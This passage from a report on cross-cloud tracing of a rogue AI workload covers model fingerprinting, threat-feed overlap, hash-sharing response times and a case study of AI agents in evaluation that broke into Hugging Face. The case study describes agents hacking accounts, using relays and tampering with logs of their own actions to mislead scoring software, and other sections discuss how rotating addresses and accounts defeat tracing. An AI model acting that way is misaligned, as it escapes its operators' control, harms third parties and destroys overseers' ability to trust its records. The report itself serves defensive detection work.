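To test this method, called TrFP, they used 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. They compared 14 of these models with all the others, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. They tried five older methods on the same models:

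| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognized | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal states at one layer | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Shifts of attention between conflicting prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
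| TrFP | Changes in the internal state from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

PCS cannot handle quantized models, so its results exclude them. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff did badly because models trained separately on similar data develop similar internal states. A stricter threshold would only partly help REEF, because in one comparison it rated a small Qwen model as closer to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

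A test that makes no errors on 672 unrelated pairs could still have a true error rate of about 0.45 percent, which would mean about 45 false matches among 10,000 tenants. Access is a greater obstacle, because someone has to open the model file and run it to get the internal states the test needs. Cloud B could do this with the architecture firm's permission, but Cloud A would have to open a private file belonging to a tenant it has little evidence against.

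A developer can also mark a model in advance, for example by training it to give a particular answer to a secret question. In tests reported by *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), such marks survived quantization, and most survived fine-tuning on two other datasets. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes marks meant to be checked through questions alone, so a provider would not need access to the weights. However, a hidden agent may not answer questions from strangers, and the developer must have added the mark before losing control of the model.

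These methods all identify a model's ancestry but not its operator. A match at another cloud is nearly conclusive if the workload runs a stolen model that its developer never released, but if it runs a popular public model, thousands of innocent tenants would match too.

### How often two observers list the same indicators

Even a durable identifier is useful only if the threat has also been active at the receiving company. The closest measurements of how often this happens come from threat feeds, which are lists of indicators that companies and volunteers publish or sell. Li, Dunn and colleagues (*Reading the Tea Leaves*, 2019) collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. They sorted the address feeds into six categories, such as spam and botnets (networks of hijacked machines), and counted how many indicators appeared in more than one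 feed.

In four of the six categories, over 97 percent of addresses appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88 percent for addresses of machines that guess passwords and 73 percent for those of machines that scan the internet for weaknesses. The hash feeds had even less in common, and the largest, with 944,257 hashes, shared almost nothing with the others. Data from 2016 gave similar results.

The hash comparison was also difficult because the feeds used several hash functions. Li and colleagues had to convert the hashes to a common type, and for one feed they could convert only 3 of 267. Cloud providers would need to agree on a hash function beforehand.

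*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors that both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, which is fairer than comparing feeds with different purposes. On average, the vendors had only 2.8 percent of IP addresses, 4.0 percent of domains and 2.5 percent of file hashes in common. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the second vendor listed it about a month later, though this estimate is based on only a few dozen cases. The vendors used different names for the groups, so some mismatches may come from disagreement about who was responsible.

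Newer work also finds little overlap between feeds. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that gathers indicators from social media in several languages. Over 31 days, each of six public comparison feeds lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 percent of the system's indicators. *TIBlender* attributes the gap to different sources of data. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) takes the low overlap that Bouwman and colleagues found as a sign that paid feeds add little coverage. That seems backwards, because if two lists barely overlap, a customer who buys the second gets mostly new indicators, whatever their quality.

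Low overlap could mean that every observer misses most of what is there, or that each one watches a different place. Li and colleagues checked this for scanning with a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where nearly all arriving traffic is unwanted. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scan feeds together contained less than 2 percent of these, and only about 10 percent of the more active ones. Yet the telescope had also recorded 85 percent of the addresses in the feeds. The feeds were mostly accurate about the addresses they listed but missed nearly all the others, partly because each vantage point was narrow.

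Nobody has a telescope for the 22 groups, so the two explanations remain hard to separate in their case. The difference matters to cloud providers. If two vendors had each seen a small part of the same set of machines, exchanging lists would help them both. If the attackers used separate machines against each vendor's customers, searching one vendor's data for the other's addresses would find nothing.

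These studies also measure something slightly different from tracing. They count how often two observers happen to notice the same indicator, whereas a receiving provider would search its records for an indicator it had been given. The SSH study shows that the difference can be large. Munteanu and colleagues found more than 21,700 compromised systems by searching deliberately, though their search covered only attackers who reuse their keys. Just 24 of those systems had been seen attacking a large network of honeypots, which are decoy machines that wait for attacks.

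### What would match on the three clouds

Cloud B can send the coordinator's address with the times of contact, the public half of the login key, the hash of the model file, and the address from which the operator ordered the GPUs. It keeps the private half of the key, so recipients cannot use the indicators to log in.

The coordinator's address leads Cloud A directly to a tenant. It also helps Cloud C, where no tenant has ever held it, because the helper programs there exchange traffic with the coordinator. The address therefore appears in Cloud C's flow records, probably for only one tenant. If Cloud B sends the address to both at the same time, they can find the whole workload in one round instead of two. This works because every part contacts the same coordinator, at an address that no honest customer uses. If the parts exchanged messages through a large public service, as many ordinary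 programs do, the flow records would match thousands of tenants.

The login key is a good second test if the operator installed it on every machine. Cloud A could offer the key to the coordinator, and Cloud C could offer it to the spare coordinator. Confidential computing would not prevent this, since the provider needs only the machine's reply, not access to its memory. The test leaves a failed login attempt in the machine's log, but machines on the internet receive them constantly.

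The model file running at Cloud B might match the copy stored at Cloud A, if Cloud A is allowed to hash its copy and the operator did not quantize the version at Cloud B. Cloud C has no copy. The program that starts the model would not match anything at the other two clouds, because they run different software. The IP address used to order the GPUs could connect all three accounts if the operator manages them from one place, but it would be far less useful if the operator used a proxy.

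The account records would not help, because the three accounts are in unrelated names. A reused phone number or email address would link them, and checking for one takes little effort, but the three companies could compare every name and card they hold and still miss the workload. The flow records are far more useful if Cloud C still has them when it receives the address.

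## How fast shared identifiers have travelled

Cloud B's warning is most useful if it arrives before the coordinator moves, and it loses most of its value once Cloud C has deleted its flow records. There are no public timings for cloud providers tracing a workload together. The best records come from companies that host pictures and videos, which have compared uploads with lists of known illegal images since about 2009. In those records, an identifier can be shared within seconds once somebody decides to send it, but that decision can take most of a day.

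### From a labelled picture to a match

Most of the shared databases work in roughly the same way:

1. A reviewer looks at a picture or video and labels it, for example as child abuse or terrorist propaganda.
2. Software computes a perceptual hash, a short code that stays similar when somebody slightly alters the picture.
3. The reviewer's organization adds the hash and the label to the database, but not the picture.
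4. Member companies download the hashes or send queries to the database.
5. When a user uploads a file, the member's software hashes it and measures how far the result is from each hash on the list.
6. If the distance is below a set threshold, the software reports a match, and the member decides what to do about it.

PDQ, a hash function that Facebook published in 2019, shows how a code can tolerate small changes. It turns a picture into shades of gray, shrinks it to 64 by 64 points, and measures how much the result resembles each of 256 wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to finer detail. For each pattern it writes a 1 if the resemblance is above the median and a 0 if it is not. The distance between two hashes *a* and *b* is the number of positions where they differ:

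*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, for *i* from 1 to 256

The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, as expected by chance. Facebook suggests counting a difference of 31 bits or fewer as a match. Saving a photograph at lower quality usually flips only a few bits, while a heavy crop or a mirror image can flip enough to prevent a match. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. PhotoDNA, the 2009 tool from Microsoft and Farid, also compares patterns of brightness, using a grid laid over the picture.

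The largest lists are of child abuse images. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports that online companies must make by law and distributes hashes to those companies. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, also distributes hashes. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, its list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 members subscribed to it that year. A person views and grades every item, and a separate team checks the grading. The assessors handled 514,831 images and videos in 2025, or about 2,000 per working day.

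That is slow compared with the software, but the delay hardly matters because the same images circulate for years. A hash that reaches the list a week late will still stop many uploads, but few of a workload's identifiers last that long.

### The terrorism database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a better guide to speed, because it has to deal with material that spreads within hours. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and it is now an independent nonprofit with 39 member platforms. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), its database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. They represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Near-identical versions count as one item, so there are about six hashes per item.

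A member that finds terrorist material hashes it and checks it against GIFCT's written criteria, then adds the hash to the shared database without any user data. When another member's software finds a match, that member reviews the file and applies its own rules. Members can also comment on one another's entries, which helps correct errors, but only about 2 percent of hashes have any feedback.

Companies that have connected or are connecting to the database include Google, Microsoft and Amazon's video service Twitch. The owners of the three largest clouds therefore already have staff who exchange identifiers with competitors under a signed agreement. But those staff deal with files that users upload for others to see, and the database holds nothing about rented machines or the accounts that rent them.

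### Emergencies from Christchurch to San Diego

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked about 1.2 million of them during upload, but the other 300,000 or so appeared on the site first. People had cropped the video, re-filmed it from screens and added graphics, and each change could stop a copy from matching the existing hashes.

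GIFCT's members then wrote an emergency procedure, the *Content Incident Protocol*, which has four conditions for use. The attack must be real, the attacker or an accomplice must have recorded or broadcast it, and the video must show murder or attempted murder. The video must also be on members' platforms, or be spreading so widely that it will inevitably reach them. No single company can start the procedure, because GIFCT's board must formally decide to do so. Members can then add hashes of the attacker's material under a special label, and GIFCT alerts the other members and the government concerned.

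The first real use came on October 9, 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The timeline in GIFCT (2019) separates the delays unusually well. GIFCT's founding members were in touch by about 5:00 a.m. Pacific time, some two hours after the attack began. Witnesses had seen a camera on the attacker, but GIFCT did not learn of the video until about 9:15, when copies were already circulating on sites outside the group. The board declared an emergency 54 minutes later, at 10:09.

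Twitch had known about the video for much longer. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the attacker's broadcast there lasted 35 minutes, and that Twitch removed the recording 30 minutes later, after about 2,200 people had watched it. This puts the removal about five hours before GIFCT learned of the video. Twitch belonged to GIFCT through Amazon, as VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response* points out, and shared the video's hash at some point after the removal, but the information evidently took hours to reach the group. The same could happen if Cloud B's fraud team closed a stolen account without telling the people who talk to other providers.

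Detection was very fast in the shooting in Buffalo, New York, on May 14, 2022. The gunman's Twitch broadcast lasted about two minutes, according to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022). GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., nearly two and a half hours after the shooting began. GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022) records that members added about 870 distinct items, most of them still images, over the next 26 hours.

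Copies still drew more than three million views, most of them from one copy on the video site Streamable. *GIFCT’s Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question*, by the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, treats this as a failure of GIFCT, although Streamable did not join GIFCT until 2024. Users of member platforms posted links to the copy, and the database could not list links. GIFCT had announced the year before the attack that it would add web addresses and PDF documents, but it had not finished the work when the attack came. Cloud providers would face the same problem if one of them found an SSH key and the others had agreed to exchange only addresses and file hashes.

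Six of the attacks for which start times are known from police and press accounts give an idea of the usual delay:

| Attack | From start of attack to activation | Added while the emergency lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Halle, 2019 | About 7 hours | Hashes of 36 distinct videos |
| Buffalo, 2022 | Nearly 2½ hours | About 870 distinct items |
| Louisville, 2023 | About 3½ hours | About 3 hashes |
| Perry, Iowa, 2024 | About 7 hours | About 7 hashes |
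| Pirkkala, Finland, 2025 | About 6 hours | 53 hashes |
| San Diego, 2026 | More than 8 hours | About 110 distinct items |

The San Diego figure is a minimum. GIFCT dates that attack to May 18, and GIFCT (2026) gives the activation time as 11:18 a.m. Eastern Time the next day.

None of these notices gives the time of the first shared hash. The activation time is the best available substitute, because activation lets members add hashes under the incident's label. It may mislead in either direction, since members are usually in contact before the board decides and the first hash may come some time after the decision. In GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023), a GIFCT working group listed the time taken to activate among the things worth measuring. The time to the first hash, and to the first match at another company, would be more useful.

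One hash can match any number of identical copies, so the number of hashes does not show how far a video spread. GIFCT's *CIP Activated in Response to Mass Violence Event in Perry, Iowa* (2024) explains that a low count usually means few people tried to alter the material. New versions can appear long after the emergency ends. Members added 53 hashes in the day after the Pirkkala stabbing, but the database held 99 by the end of the year. Similarly, a list of a workload's identifiers would need updating for as long as the operator kept changing them.

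GIFCT replaced the protocol in September 2025 with three kinds of response (GIFCT, 2025). A Perpetrator Content Incident covers material the attacker produced and is the only kind that opens the database to new hashes. A Digital Footprint Incident covers an attacker who left no recording but had a significant presence online. An Incident Advisory covers unclear or drawn-out events. The Digital Footprint Incident is the closest to tracing a workload, because members exchange information about one person's activity on several services and have no file to match.

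The annual reports count seven activations in 2024 and 14 in 2025, although GIFCT's current list has only five for 2024. The increase came from events without hash sharing, as activations that allowed members to add hashes fell from four to two. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 21 activations between January and October 2, 2026, seven of them with hash sharing, and GIFCT's *News* reports three more with hash sharing later in October. So members now get regular practice, which cloud providers would lack if escaped AI systems were rare.

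### Reports that arrive in a day and wait for a week

INHOPE is an association of 57 hotlines in 52 countries that take reports of online child abuse material. When a hotline finds that an illegal picture is on a server abroad, it passes the web address to the hotline in that country, which notifies the hosting company and the police. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* credits local hotlines with cutting removal times from "up to 41 days" to "as little as 1.4 days".

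Both figures measure how long it takes to get a known web page removed, not how fast a hash spreads or how soon anyone detects the material. INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) calls them "response times" in one place and "removal times" in another. One figure is a good result and the other a bad one. In the annual report's breakdown, 69 percent of removals took more than seven days, so the average removal must have taken at least 4.8 days, and 1.4 days can't be the average for those cases.

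Hosting companies received 76 percent of the web addresses on the day of the report, but only 10 percent of the removals happened within a day. Analysts enter these times by hand and treat the task as a low priority, so the true times may be shorter. Even so, the gap between receiving a report and acting on it is large.

These recipients resemble cloud providers more than GIFCT's members do, because they rent out servers and have to act against a customer. They also have an easier job than Clouds A and C, because the report gives the exact page and they don't have to search for it. Some hosts are slow because they do not want to cooperate, and INHOPE warns that site operators often relaunch material in another country immediately after a takedown. An operator with a spare coordinator could relaunch a workload in much the same way.

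### Rivals under the same attack

Cloud companies have worked together quickly when all of them were under attack. In August 2023, somebody began flooding websites behind Google, Cloudflare and AWS with a technique now known as Rapid Reset. It exploited HTTP/2, a common standard for web traffic that lets a browser send many requests over one connection and cancel those it no longer needs. The attacker's machines repeatedly sent requests and canceled them immediately. A canceled request did not count toward the limit on open requests, but the server had already started work on it.

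Cloudflare noticed the attacks on August 25, 2023, and AWS recorded them on August 28 and 29. Google measured a peak of 398 million requests per second, Cloudflare 201 million and AWS 155 million. Cloudflare estimated that the attacker had used only about 20,000 machines. Google later wrote that it had exchanged intelligence and countermeasures with other companies while the attacks were continuing. The three companies published their accounts together on October 10, 46 days after Cloudflare noticed the attacks.

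The companies kept the flaw secret for those 46 days so that the makers of web server software could prepare fixes before more attackers learned the technique. They shared information privately much faster than that, but did not publish the time of the first message.

The case shows that these rivals have working contacts between their security teams and will use them under pressure. They had strong reasons to cooperate, because each could see the attack on its own network and none could fix the standard alone. They exchanged a description of a technique, which identified no customer. But in the invented example, Cloud B would be asking Clouds A and C to investigate paying tenants when neither sees anything wrong. Amazon's work with Microsoft against APT29 is closer to that example in content, but it has no published timings either.

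### Why a program is harder to find than a video

A copy of the Halle video is useful to a propagandist only if it still looks like the original, which limits how much anyone can change it. Perceptual hashing relies on this limit. Programs are not limited in the same way, because a rewritten or quantized version can do the same job.

Video platforms also have the file they need to check, because users must upload it before anyone can watch it. The platform can therefore hash every upload and compare it with millions of entries in a fraction of a second. A cloud provider usually has only traces in flow records and account logs, which it may store in several systems and different formats.

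Video matches are also quicker to confirm. A reviewer who has seen the original can recognize a copy in seconds. An analyst at Cloud A who finds that a tenant exchanged traffic with a suspicious address has to work out why, and there may be an innocent explanation. A Lantern member has a similar task after receiving a signal about an account.

Video matching still fails, and cloud providers should expect similar failures. The Counter Extremism Project reports in *Clip from Halle Shooter’s Video Included in Neo-Nazi Propaganda Video on YouTube* that a clip from the Halle recording appeared inside a neo-Nazi video on YouTube four days after the attack. It stayed up for about 16 hours, although YouTube was a founding member of GIFCT. The file was public, the database was working and everyone agreed that the material should be removed. Cloud providers searching for a hidden program would have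 none of these advantages, so GIFCT's times are probably close to the best they could expect.

### Adding up the delays

The time from the arrival of a workload to a confirmed match at another company is a sum of five parts:

*T* = *t*(detection) + *t*(release) + *t*(transmission) + *t*(search) + *t*(confirmation)

| Part | What takes the time | Main kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing that something is wrong and linking it to a tenant | Both; software raises an alarm and somebody has to take it seriously |
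| Decision to release | Choosing indicators and getting approval from lawyers and managers | Human |
| Transmission | Sending a short message and checking the sender | Technical; seconds or minutes |
| Log search | Running queries on stored records | Mostly technical; minutes if the records are indexed, hours if they are scattered |
| Confirmation | Deciding whether a hit is a false match | Human |

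Suppose the operator of the invented workload replaces every machine at once every six hours, and each new machine gets a new address. Cloud B finds the coordinator's address at a random point in this cycle, so the address has three hours left on average. If Cloud A confirms the match *h* hours after detection, the chance that the coordinator still has this address is 1 − *h*/6, or zero if *h* is six or more.

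The times below are assumptions. The hour assumed for a practiced team to decide is close to the 54 minutes GIFCT's board took after learning of the Halle video.

| | No preparation | Practiced team | Release approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 24 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Decision to release | 24 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Transmission | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
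| Log search | 4 hours | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Confirmation | 8 hours | 1 hour | 14 minutes |
| Total | 60 hours 1 minute | 6 hours 21 minutes | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Total after detection | 36 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 21 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Chance that the address is still in use | 0% | 61% | 92% |

Steps done by people take up 85 percent of the practiced team's time after detection. A faster connection between the companies would save the team less than a minute, while approving certain indicators for release in advance would save nearly an hour. If Cloud A then had to send a second warning to Cloud C, and that took as long as the first, the team's chance of finishing before the machines changed would fall to 22 percent. With advance approval, it would be 83 percent.

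GIFCT has done some of this preparation. Its members have agreed on what qualifies and signed the contracts, but they still need a board decision in each emergency. Regulators are beginning to ask individual platforms to prepare as well. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, announced in *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) that it would use its codes to tell platforms to have a protocol ready for sudden surges of illegal material. Cloud providers could approve a short list of indicators beforehand, such as the coordinator's address with its times of use, and have lawyers consider anything that names a person case by case.

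An address sent with its times of use still leads Cloud A to the right tenant 36 hours later, so missing the six-hour deadline need not end the search. Even if the operator has replaced the machine six times within the same account, Cloud A can use the control log to find the current one, as long as it keeps its logs for more than a few days. To prevent this, the operator would also have to change accounts, which requires new papers, another card or another stolen key each time. If the operator does that every six hours, the old tenant will be empty when Cloud A looks, and the search will depend on something that moved to the new account, such as the login key.

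The deadline matters more when the companies want to shut everything down at the same time. A list of addresses compiled over 36 hours would be six generations out of date, and some of those addresses might by then belong to other customers. Each company would do better to keep watching the tenant it has found and look up that tenant's current machines at shutdown.

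## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the closest public case to the invented workload on three clouds. The models ran on OpenAI's machines, did part of their work through an application at a cloud company, and kept files in somebody's account at another company. Hugging Face found the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI did not realize that its own models were responsible until a week after the activity had ended. Both companies have published dated accounts of the incident, so readers can measure how long it took to link the intrusion to OpenAI's models and see which identifiers produced the link.

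### How the two companies made the link

Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which puts the first recorded action at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on July 11, about two days after the first action.

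The date Hugging Face detected the attack is less clear. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday, July 16, places the detection "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday, July 11. Both could be right if software raised an alarm over the weekend and staff responded on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

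In the disclosure, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know which model was behind it. It had already revoked the stolen credentials and gone to the police.

OpenAI then got in touch, but as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this inquiry to July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. OpenAI's written report, published three weeks after the talk, gives July 17 and is probably more careful.

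At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to the evaluation and began stopping the runs at 17:37, but did not yet know that Hugging Face was involved. The models had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI preserved those files as it removed them from public view. On July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response.

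That made a connection possible but did not prove it, since two unrelated intruders can hold the same stolen key. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation: the hostname of an OpenAI software server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models the next day.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded action, July 9 | Link between the two investigations, July 20 | About 11 days |
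| First data taken from Hugging Face's production systems, July 11 | Last recorded action, July 13 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Last recorded action, July 13 | OpenAI's alert, July 19 | 5 days 22 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | Link | 4 days |
| OpenAI's inquiry as a customer, July 17 | Link | 3 days |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | Start of the shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | Link | 12 to 36 hours |

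The last figure is a range because OpenAI gives no hour for the exchange on July 20. Of the delays summed in the previous section, OpenAI's own detection made up 87 to 95 percent of the time from the first action to the link. OpenAI's staff had an answer within the day once they had a credential they could ask about.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before it was linked to its source, and for much of that week it had good evidence but no suspect. Faster detection would have limited the damage at Hugging Face, but it would not have revealed where the models were running.

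### What each company could see

In a July 28 update, OpenAI said its models had entered four accounts, each at a different outside service. The models used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. They also used public web tools, such as sites for pasting code or taking screenshots of pages, without breaking into any accounts there. The table covers the companies whose role is known. Only OpenAI and Hugging Face have described their evidence in detail, so the other rows are based partly on what such services normally record.

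| Company | Its part | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the models | The models' transcripts and messages; requests leaving its network | What Hugging Face had found |
| Hugging Face | The target | Its own logs; which credentials the intruder took; an OpenAI hostname; the Organization 1 account | Who ran the models |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Its application served as the relay | The code that strangers submitted | Who the strangers were |
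| Modal | Rented out the machines under that application | The customer's account, usage and traffic | Whether the customer approved of what was running |
| Organization 1 | Stored files in a user's account | Uploads, downloads and logins | That the owner had not made them |
| Operators of public web tools | Passed on or displayed small pieces of data | Requests to their own site | Everything else |

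Modal and Organization 1 were in much the same position as Clouds A and C in the invented example. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had built its application to run code from anyone on the internet, so code from a stranger was not suspicious. Organization 1 saw a login with a valid credential, which had leaked publicly some time before.

The models began running code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on July 9, about 44 hours before they first took data from Hugging Face's production systems. They first uploaded files to Organization 1 that evening, about 34 hours before they took the data. A warning from one of these companies during those hours was probably the best chance anyone outside OpenAI had to prevent the Hugging Face breach, but neither company had a reason to send one.

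OpenAI had more evidence. Its responders had opened a security incident over unusual activity on July 5. The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* reports that one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the internet without permission a month before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sharing threat indicators between companies cannot make up for an operator's failure to pursue a warning it has seen.

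The cloud companies that rent machines to Hugging Face also held evidence, because the models used Hugging Face's credentials to issue commands on those clouds. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the models had marked every destructive command as a trial run, which the cloud simulates but does not carry out. A long series of such commands would stand out in a control log. Cloud providers could describe that pattern to one another, although careful administrators also make trial runs.

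Hugging Face's fullest evidence came from a Modal customer's application. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the models' logs from that application and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Its July 16 disclosure already mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, so it probably had the logs by then. A cloud provider tracing a workload would want this kind of record, but Hugging Face got it during an emergency, not through any arrangement with Modal.

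The public learned of Modal's part on July 28, when its technology chief confirmed it to reporters. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described Modal as the second company the agents had hacked. The next day Hugging Face edited its own report of the incident to make clear that Modal's infrastructure had not been breached. The indicator that pointed to Modal was accurate, but readers could easily conclude that Modal had failed to protect its platform, when in fact one of its customers had left access open.

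### Which identifiers could have matched sooner

The OpenAI hostname was the best indicator to share because OpenAI could have recognized the name of its own server without searching any logs. By July 16, Hugging Face's analysis software had extracted indicators from the recorded events, though the company has not said whether the hostname was among them. If it was, Hugging Face could have included it in its reply to OpenAI's inquiry on July 17, and the two companies would probably have found the link that day.

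Hugging Face may not have known whose server it was, especially if the name meant something only inside OpenAI. In that case, it could have sent the name privately to the security teams of the ten or so largest AI developers. This would have taken one message to each developer and revealed nothing about any customer.

A match on July 17 would have come too late to help Hugging Face, where the activity had stopped four days earlier. But OpenAI's evaluation was still running, and on July 19 models in it gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own systems. With two days' notice, OpenAI could have stopped the runs before that happened.

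The stolen credentials could have matched even earlier. Copies of some Hugging Face credentials were on an OpenAI server by 05:04 on July 11, 26 minutes after the first data left Hugging Face's production systems. Cryptographic hashes fail easily on program files, but they suit credentials well because a credential with one wrong character no longer works. Hugging Face could have sent OpenAI hashes of the stolen credentials without revealing the credentials themselves, and OpenAI could have compared them with hashes of every credential in its stored files. The models encrypted a good deal, though, and the search would have missed any encrypted copies.

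A credential remains useful as an identifier after it is revoked. Hugging Face had replaced two credentials before OpenAI asked about them, and it could still recognize them. A provider can therefore lock an intruder out at once and keep using the old credential to look for other parts of the workload.

The Organization 1 account might also have helped trace the models, since they used it from July 9 to 13 and the platform could list every address that had logged in. It is not public whether any of those addresses belonged to OpenAI. The addresses that Hugging Face saw would probably have helped little, because they would have led first to Modal's customer or to a public web tool. Hugging Face described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and control points that moved by themselves, as critics of address lists would expect. But the stolen account stayed in use for five days, and the credentials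 and the hostname could still be matched a week after the attack. That is some evidence against the view that every identifier changes too fast to be useful, although these models had no particular reason to guard against companies comparing their records.

Before July 20, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly and reported it to the police, but neither step linked it to OpenAI. The public disclosure contained no list of indicators. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay published later that month, also leaves out hostnames and indicators. Omitting such details from a public document is sensible, since they could help the next intruder, but other companies had almost nothing to compare with their own records. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face went to the police,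 but there is no sign that investigators connected the intrusion with OpenAI.

Direct contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face worked only on the second attempt. The companies were already talking on July 17, and each had identifiers in its systems that the other would have recognized. They did not compare these identifiers, because OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. A standard request to exchange a few hostnames and hashed credentials whenever one company asks another about a breach might have saved three days.

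### What outside investigators found

The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the incident at OpenAI's request, but their work contains little about detection or notification. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the models behaved and coordinated. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI limited the inquiry to July 7–13, so it stops before Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's alert and the exchange on July 20.

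The incident showed how much evidence one company can hold without acting on it. About 1,200 agents, each a running copy of a model, exchanged about 70,000 messages on OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents also altered records of their own actions to mislead the software scoring them. Investigators should therefore check logs that a workload could reach against logs that it couldn't, as Hugging Face did when it compared the recovered logs with its own platform's logs.

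Other investigators found evidence that both companies had missed. On September 11, the founders of Parse, a startup, learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. They looked for more traces and found a large set of links on a public link-shortening site. They and several colleagues used the links to recover more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code and data. They describe the search in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They told Hugging Face on September 21, which was 70 days after the last recorded action, and told OpenAI three days later.

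Hugging Face replied that the material duplicated what it already had and that it had revoked the credentials in July. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but had not known about these links. So two cooperating companies, with the security firm CrowdStrike helping OpenAI, had left public evidence untouched for more than two months. The agents had created almost a million links, and the site's operator could presumably have noticed them if anyone had asked it to look.

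Parse waited even longer, at least 73 days from its last possible contact with the agents in June. OpenAI had said in July that it would notify the owners of services directly, in a passage about accounts that its models had entered. That promise could easily exclude a company whose public product the models only tried to use, yet the search that uncovered the links began with Parse's records.

Neither company has announced a standing channel for exchanging indicators since the incident. OpenAI is writing a protocol that would settle who decides whether to notify affected parties. It also admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives defenders access to its models for security work, which is useful but does not involve sharing indicators. Neither company's account mentions competition law as an obstacle in July, though an antitrust dispute followed in the autumn. The need for a channel has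 grown, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said within weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### If the operator hides or does not exist

The link depended mostly on OpenAI, which preserved the files, recognized what was in them, contacted Hugging Face and answered its questions. An operator running the same workload in secret would have done none of this. Hugging Face could still have traced the activity to Modal's customer and Organization 1, because both appeared in its own evidence, but it might not have been able to trace it to the models.

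The identifiers would also have been less useful. The hostname helped because it belonged to an established company that would recognize it, but a hidden operator could use a new name that nobody would recognize. OpenAI could match the credentials because it was free to read files that its own models had left behind. If the models had been running on rented GPUs at Cloud B, the credentials would have been on a tenant's disk, which Cloud B normally may not search. Organization 1 or Modal would have been best placed to continue the trace, using records of who had connected to the account or the application.

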